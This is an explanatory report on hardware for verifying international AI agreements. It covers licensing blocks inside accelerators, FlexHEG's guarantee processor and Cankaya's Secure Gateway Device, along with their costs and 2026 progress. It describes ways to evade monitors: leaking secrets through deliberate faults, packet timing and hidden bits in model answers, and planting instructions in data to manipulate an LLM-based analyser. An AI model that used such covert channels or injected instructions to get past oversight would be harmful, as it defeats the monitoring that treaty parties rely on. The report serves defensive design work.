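### Licensing blocks inside the accelerator

Petrie's off-switch uses thousands of small security blocks spread through the accelerator. Each block starts with a usage allowance of zero when the chip powers on, and the allowance falls with every operation the block controls. To refill the allowance, the block generates a random number and waits for a licence signed for that number. If the allowance runs out, the block stops doing some essential task, such as routing data between parts of the chip.

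The block stores only a public key, so an attacker who opens it finds no secret to steal. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100, and a thief would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits around them. This is a sensible defence against the main attacker Petrie considers, a secret billion-dollar project outside government to unlock many stolen chips.

A state that controls the accelerator's design could add a path around the blocks before manufacture instead of attacking them one by one. Petrie proposes auditing the layout, confirming that every path passes through several blocks, then taking apart a sample of chips and photographing them. The blocks are tiny, but trusting them requires inspecting the whole accelerator, which a separate module was meant to make unnecessary.

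A separate module could halt the accelerator from outside by blocking its network link. It would have to sit in the path of the traffic, so a fault could stop legitimate work, whereas a passive tap can fail without interrupting anything. Any power to halt the accelerator also creates a new target for attack. The prover's rival might withhold licences in a crisis, and Petrie warns that destroying every copy of the licensing keys would permanently disable the chips.

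### Fixed circuits and changing rules

Engineers can prove once what a fixed circuit does, and inspectors can check that the silicon matches the design. But AI rules written for one kind of system may not suit the next. A circuit that counts the operations in a training run would help enforce a compute threshold, but it would not detect whether a company had used an approved model for a banned purpose.

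In Petrie and Aarne's design, updates to the guarantee processor could change the checks, the limits or even who approves later updates. They also consider a minimum set of permissions that no update could remove, which would protect operators from excessive restrictions. But nobody could repair a security flaw in this permanent part without the users' cooperation.

The hash from Cankaya's tap commits the prover to the same data whatever the inspectors decide to look for, so they can write new analysis software without changing the tap. They can also run better software on old records, so a cheater has to hide from future methods as well as current ones.

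Analysing the traffic later works only if the prover keeps the data or can recreate it exactly. At 0.77 gigabits a second, a year of traffic from 256 GPUs would fill about three petabytes before compression. New software also can't recover data the tap never captured. If the tap records only prompts and answers, a software update won't let it verify a later agreement that depends on what accelerators exchange during training. Because the analysis happens afterwards, it can expose violations but not prevent them.

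### Moving the complicated work to a guarded room

Cankaya proposes replaying and analysing the sampled records in an isolated facility, probably inside the prover's data centre. At least three sets of equipment from different suppliers would run the same analysis, and no result would leave the facility unless their outputs matched.

This moves much of the trusted base to the computers that interpret the records. A claim that the prover obeyed the rules depends on their analysis as well as the hashes, so the verifier must be able to trust them even if its tap is perfect. Cankaya accepts that these complex, programmable machines have a larger attack surface. Some might run language models to judge how the prover used its AI, and the prover could try to manipulate such a model with instructions hidden in the data.

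Relocation still has practical advantages. A site with 200,000 GPUs has about 780 units of 256 GPUs, each of which might need a tap. The analysis equipment might fill as few as three racks, because it examines only samples and can work slowly. Guards can watch three racks much more closely than a whole data centre. Mistakes in the analysis are also easier to correct. If a trojan corrupts an analysis, another machine can repeat it from the same records, whereas traffic that the tap failed to record may be permanently lost.

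In return, the prover takes on a new risk of leaks, because the facility handles the prover's model weights and customers' data in readable form and the verifier controls some of the machines there. Cankaya tolerates leaks of up to kilobits a second from the prover's own servers, but says that even a few bits leaked from the facility could matter. A verifier's machine could leak one bit each time it deliberately failed, so the parties would have to agree how many failures to allow. At one failure a day, the machine could reveal a 256-bit encryption key in under nine months.

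If every data centre had its own facility, no sensitive data would have to leave the site, but there would be more rooms to guard. A shared facility would be easier to protect, but the prover would have to send its secrets there.

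## Do both states need to trust the same chip?

Two rival states could develop one openly documented verification chip, inspect it together and agree to trust its reports. Alternatively, each state could use a chip that only it trusts, and the two could check each other's chips by comparing results. With a shared chip, even the state with more reason to doubt it has to be convinced. Separate chips avoid that problem, but they work only for calculations that one side can repeat to check the other side's chip.

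### The case for a shared chip

FlexHEG's guarantee processor is the most developed proposal for a shared chip. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* describes a design that would be fully open source and auditable, so that all parties could trust it, and that would resist tampering even by states. Baker and colleagues apply the same idea to devices outside the accelerator, such as network taps that both sides have vetted. *Verification for International AI Governance* also discusses the mutual verification of hardware and code. In practice, both states would have to read the specification and the RTL, rerun the proofs, and take apart a jointly chosen sample of chips.

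A shared chip can do jobs whose results nobody else can check, such as certifying that a secret model complied with the rules. The verifier couldn't recalculate that result without seeing the model. Disputes would also be simpler, because if both states accept the chip, a mismatch between the prover's records and the chip's is evidence against the prover.

The drawback is that both states depend on the same design, so a state that found a flaw could exploit every copy, much as one timing leak affected a whole family of Infineon chips. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya calls a custom chip with a transparent design and supply chain the "naive approach", because it is very hard to prove that a capable state has hidden nothing.

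### How the Secure Gateway Device works

The most detailed design for separate chips is the Secure Gateway Device, which Cankaya and four co-authors proposed in April 2026 in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. The device sits between a data centre and the outside world, just inside the point where the operator removes the encryption used on the internet, so the verifier's chip can read everything that passes. The prover can accept this because the chip has only one route for sending anything to the verifier, which the prover watches.

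A chatbot's answer leaves the data centre like this:

1. **Agreeing on random numbers.** Each side has its own random-number generator. The two generators commit to numbers and reveal them, as in the joint draw of chips to destroy, and the gateway combines the numbers bit by bit. If the prover's number is 1011 and the verifier's is 0110, the result is 1101, with a 1 wherever the two differ. Neither side can steer the result. The generators prepare these numbers in bulk and use them in a fixed order, so the traffic doesn't have to wait.
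2. **Rewriting the headers.** Every packet has fields that the sender can fill fairly freely, such as port and sequence numbers, and a cheater could spell out a message in them. The gateway overwrites these fields with the agreed random numbers and sets any padding to zero. A fixed rule would also remove hidden messages, but it would let outside hackers predict the fields and hijack connections.
3. **Sending a fresh signal.** The gateway stores the packets briefly and sends them on at fixed times. This removes messages hidden in the gaps between packets. Because the gateway generates new light, it also removes any message hidden in the light's phase or polarisation.
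4. **Hashing the contents.** The verifier's chip hashes the contents of a group of packets and sends only the hash towards the verifier.
5. **Re-timing the hashes.** The hashes pass through a device that the prover controls, which stops the verifier's chip from signalling by sending them early or late. The verifier's chip watches the far side of this device to make sure that the hashes haven't changed.
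6. **Checking the hashes.** A passive splitter, which divides the light in a fibre without any electronics, gives the prover a copy of everything sent to the verifier. The prover hashes its own record of the traffic and compares the results. Optical isolators, which let light through in only one direction, prevent the prover from interfering with the verifier's end of the link.

The hashes could still reveal text if each one covered too little of it. A language model chooses each token from about 200,000 possibilities, so the verifier could hash them all in advance and recognise any token sent on its own. The designers calculate that a single chip as fast as those used for Bitcoin mining could make about 5 × 10²⁰ guesses in a month. That is enough to recover up to about seven tokens of sensible text if the message contains nothing else unpredictable. They suggest putting at least ten tokens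 in each message, or hashing around 100 packets together.

### What both sides still have to inspect

| Part | Who has to trust it | How the other side is protected |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing chip | Verifier | The prover recalculates the hashes |
| Re-timer for the hashes | Prover | The verifier's chip compares the hashes before and after |
| Random-number generators | Each side trusts its own | Each side commits before seeing the other's number |
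| Gateway that rewrites packets | Neither, if both check its output | Both compare the rewritten fields with the agreed numbers |
| Splitters, isolators and fibres | Both | Both inspect and test them |
| Enclosure and building | Both | Both guard or monitor them |

The splitters and isolators are much easier to inspect than a chip because they don't need transistors. Inspectors could measure how much light leaves each port of a splitter, and shine light backwards through an isolator to check that it blocks the beam. They would also have to rule out electronics hidden in the housing. These parts are cheap enough for both sides to destroy plenty of samples during inspection.

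Splitters weaken the signal. One that sends 10% of the light to the copy leaves 90% for the original link, and three in a row leave 73%. This weakening matters most for the very fast links between accelerators, where Cankaya says the feasibility of splitters depends on unresolved questions.

The enclosure matters because the verifier's chip can read the prover's traffic. If the chip could also send radio signals or vary its power use in a way outsiders could measure, it could leak that traffic without using the watched fibre. Both sides therefore have to check the power supply, the shielding and the route of every cable.

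### A trojan the prover won't report

Recalculating the hashes protects the prover from the verifier, but it protects the verifier much less. If a trojan made the verifier's chip skip marked packets, the prover could hide the trojan by leaving those packets out of its own calculation, as it could with a trojan in the transceiver. So the verifier still has to make sure that its own chip is sound.

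One way to avoid relying on a single chip is to use several from different makers and compare their outputs. This works only if the chips don't share a flaw. Suppose three chips each have a 1% chance of missing the marked packets. If those chances are independent, all three will miss them one time in a million. If there is also a 0.1% chance that all three contain the same trojan, perhaps in a block licensed from one supplier, the risk rises to about one in a thousand. Adding a fourth chip with the same block would barely reduce that risk.

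Cankaya's advice about independent suppliers for the replay devices therefore applies here too. The gateway paper also recommends FPGAs, because an attacker can't know what circuit the buyer will load. Military users already buy FPGAs through specially protected supply chains. An attacker could still target the parts that every buyer uses, such as the circuit that loads the configuration. Both suppliers might also buy the same signal processor for turning light into bits.

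### Faults that carry messages

A single deliberate fault can reveal more than one bit, because its timing also carries information. If the verifier's chip produces a million hashes a day and spoils one of them, the choice of which one can carry log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits. At one fault a day, the chip could leak a 256-bit encryption key in 13 days. The prover's re-timer could hold back each hash until the prover had confirmed it, but then the verifier might suspect the prover of blocking inconvenient hashes and calling them faulty.

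The prover can use the same trick by making its own hardware appear to fail. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* uses Meta's public data on training failures to estimate that a site with 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 unexpected failures a day. If each failure cuts off an answer of up to 8,000 tokens, the stopping point can carry about 13 bits, or around a kilobit a day in total. The designers suggest watching for suspicious failure rates. If that isn't enough, the gateway could add false failures at random so that an outside accomplice couldn't tell which were signals.

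A prover can hide more data in the timing of its packets. The designers estimate that it could hide up to 19 bits in the number of packets it sends during each 10-millisecond window, or 1,900 bits a second. Reordering packets from many different connections could carry far more. To prevent both, the gateway would have to set the order of the connections and the number of packets each one sends per window.

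The largest leak is through the AI's answers. With the kind of checking that Rinberg and colleagues tested, about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token could still get through. A site with 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens a second each could then leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, since it assumes the site runs at full capacity and the prover manipulates every answer. Even so, the gateway isn't sufficient without a way to check the answers closely.

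Exact replay would remove most of this freedom. Alternatively, the gateway could choose the tokens. The cluster would send it about 50 likely tokens with their probabilities, and the gateway would add a little noise and pick one. The noise would have to be large enough to hide rounding differences but too small to harm the answers. The paper estimates that this exchange would add less than 0.02% to the time needed to generate each token. However, the gateway would then have another complicated job that both sides would have to check.

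### When the two sides disagree

A mismatch shows that something went wrong but not who caused it. The verifier's chip may have failed, or produced output meant to leak a secret. The prover may also have altered its own record and blamed the chip. The verifier can't look at the original traffic to find out, because the system exists partly to keep that traffic private.

The two sides could send an agreed test message through the chip, but a trojan that acted only once would pass the test. They could also connect spare chips to the same traffic. This would identify one broken chip, but it wouldn't settle a case in which all the verifier's chips disagreed with the prover. Cankaya wants a procedure for investigating mismatches, which would have to cover such cases, but its details remain open.

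A shared chip could be useful as a tie-breaker. The states wouldn't have to trust it for everyday reports, so a hidden flaw in it would do less damage. The gateway doesn't rely on a shared chip, but its designers accept that transparent designs and supply chains could add another layer of defence.

### What the gateway assumes about the site

All of this assumes that the gateway is the only way in or out. The designers leave physical monitoring to others and compare the problem to an insider threat, because the prover owns the building and is trying to communicate secretly with its own machines. They also do not limit hidden messages going into the data centre. A user's prompt can contain almost anything, so an accomplice could send instructions to a secret program inside. The gateway is meant to keep the results in, but the designers say they still need to work out what damage a program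 could do with a very small outgoing channel.

Verification chips, whether separate or shared, can't reveal a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about. A commenter raised this objection when Cankaya's draft appeared on the forum LessWrong as *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, and argued that the states need mutually trusted chip tracking. Cankaya agreed that the problem was very important but considered it out of scope and thought its solutions were more political than technical.

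Under *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US–China slowdown, the two states would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, locate all existing ones, and move them into data centres that both sides can audit, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. In a summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that states could declare. The gateway could monitor those sites, but the states would have to rely on intelligence agencies and chip records for the rest.

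### Why a small chip helps in both cases

If the states share a chip, both have to inspect all of it, and each extra function adds something else to negotiate. If they use separate chips, each state needs at least one that it can trust without relying on its rival's factories. This is much easier with a small hashing chip, because a state could make it in an older domestic factory and photograph it in its own laboratory.

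Separate chips also avoid the problem of secret layouts. The verifier can inspect its own chip without showing the layout to the prover, since the prover checks only the chip's output. A simple job matters as much as a small die here, because anyone can recalculate a hash exactly, while two machines assessing whether a company had misused its model might reasonably give different answers.

The rest of the gateway isn't small, because rewriting packets without breaking connections takes about 200 bytes of memory per open connection, or 40 megabytes for 200,000 connections. If this memory were on the chip and used six transistors per bit, it would need about 1.9 billion transistors, more than the rough estimate for FlexHEG's guarantee processor. Memory is repetitive and neither side has to trust the gateway blindly, but any device that checks the rewriting as it happens would probably need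 a similar table of connections. The designers would spread the work across many devices, perhaps one for each large group of servers.

### Lead times and costs

| Work | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG's processor block | 10 to 40 person-years | Design only |
| A version of FlexHEG that operators could retrofit | Under two years | Design and testing |
| Accelerators with FlexHEG built in | 3.7 to 7.9 years | Replacing unmodified accelerators in frontier development |
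| Demonstration gateway | A small team for a few months | One AI server, an FPGA gateway and one verification server |
| Stored traffic for 100,000 GPUs | About €22.5 million | Hard drives for a year of outgoing answers, without compression |
| Plan A's first verification hardware | Single-digit billions, according to Rodriguez and Cox | The initial hardware for the whole agreement |

The first three estimates come from Petrie and Aarne and from Scher and Thiergart, and the next two come from the gateway paper. The gateway looks much cheaper. If "a small team for a few months" means five people for six months, the demonstration would take 2.5 person-years, a sixteenth to a quarter of the work of designing FlexHEG's processor. The designers expect the parts to cost less than the engineers' time.

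This comparison is too favourable to the gateway, because a demonstration doesn't have to survive attacks by a state. The designers' simulation of the packet rewriting ran at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,600 times too slow for a 100-gigabit link. Other researchers have run similar functions at that speed on network switches, so closing the gap looks like an engineering problem. Protecting the supply chain of a finished device and persuading two governments to accept the installation could take much longer than building the electronics.

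### Engineering progress in 2026

Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that researchers had mostly agreed on a minimum viable product, the simplest version worth building. The prover would declare its work, and the verifier would check it using devices outside the accelerators and a separate computing cluster with tightly limited outgoing messages. The system is meant to work without requiring both sides to trust either side's chips.

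Progress on the parts is uneven. Amodo Design, an engineering firm, published a status report on the network taps and repeated calculations that Plan A requires. According to *Fides*, an open-source software project based on the plan, Amodo graded 17 areas of work: four as active, six as not started, seven as not on track and one as uncertain. Those grades add up to 18, not 17, so at least one figure is wrong, but either way most of the work was behind or hadn't begun. The areas not started included software that reproduces its results exactly and new kinds of tap.

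Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* adds, from the same report, that the algorithms had made significant progress but other areas were behind schedule: the security of the computers that repeat the work, the reporting of results, the checking of installed taps, and physical security and audits. Both sides would depend on these delayed areas most if they used separate chips. Red-teaming, in which specialists try to defeat the system, had not started for the repeated calculations.

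Amodo Design is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 accelerators. The pilot combines network taps with DiFR, a way of checking an AI's answers that allows for small rounding differences.

The startup Lucid Computing is setting up a broader test on 16 H100s at a government-funded research institute. The institute's red team will choose its own attacks, including replacing firmware, faking power readings, hiding network traffic and tampering with the hardware. Lucid has committed to publishing the results even if the attacks succeed. The project is due to last 18 months. There appear to be no published results yet from red-team attacks on a complete system.

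Even a good result from Lucid would be only indirect evidence for the gateway. Lucid's first version relies partly on signed reports from commercial processors and accelerators, which a rival state would have reason to doubt. Lucid says that the system isn't ready for a treaty and that nobody has solved how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 accelerators.
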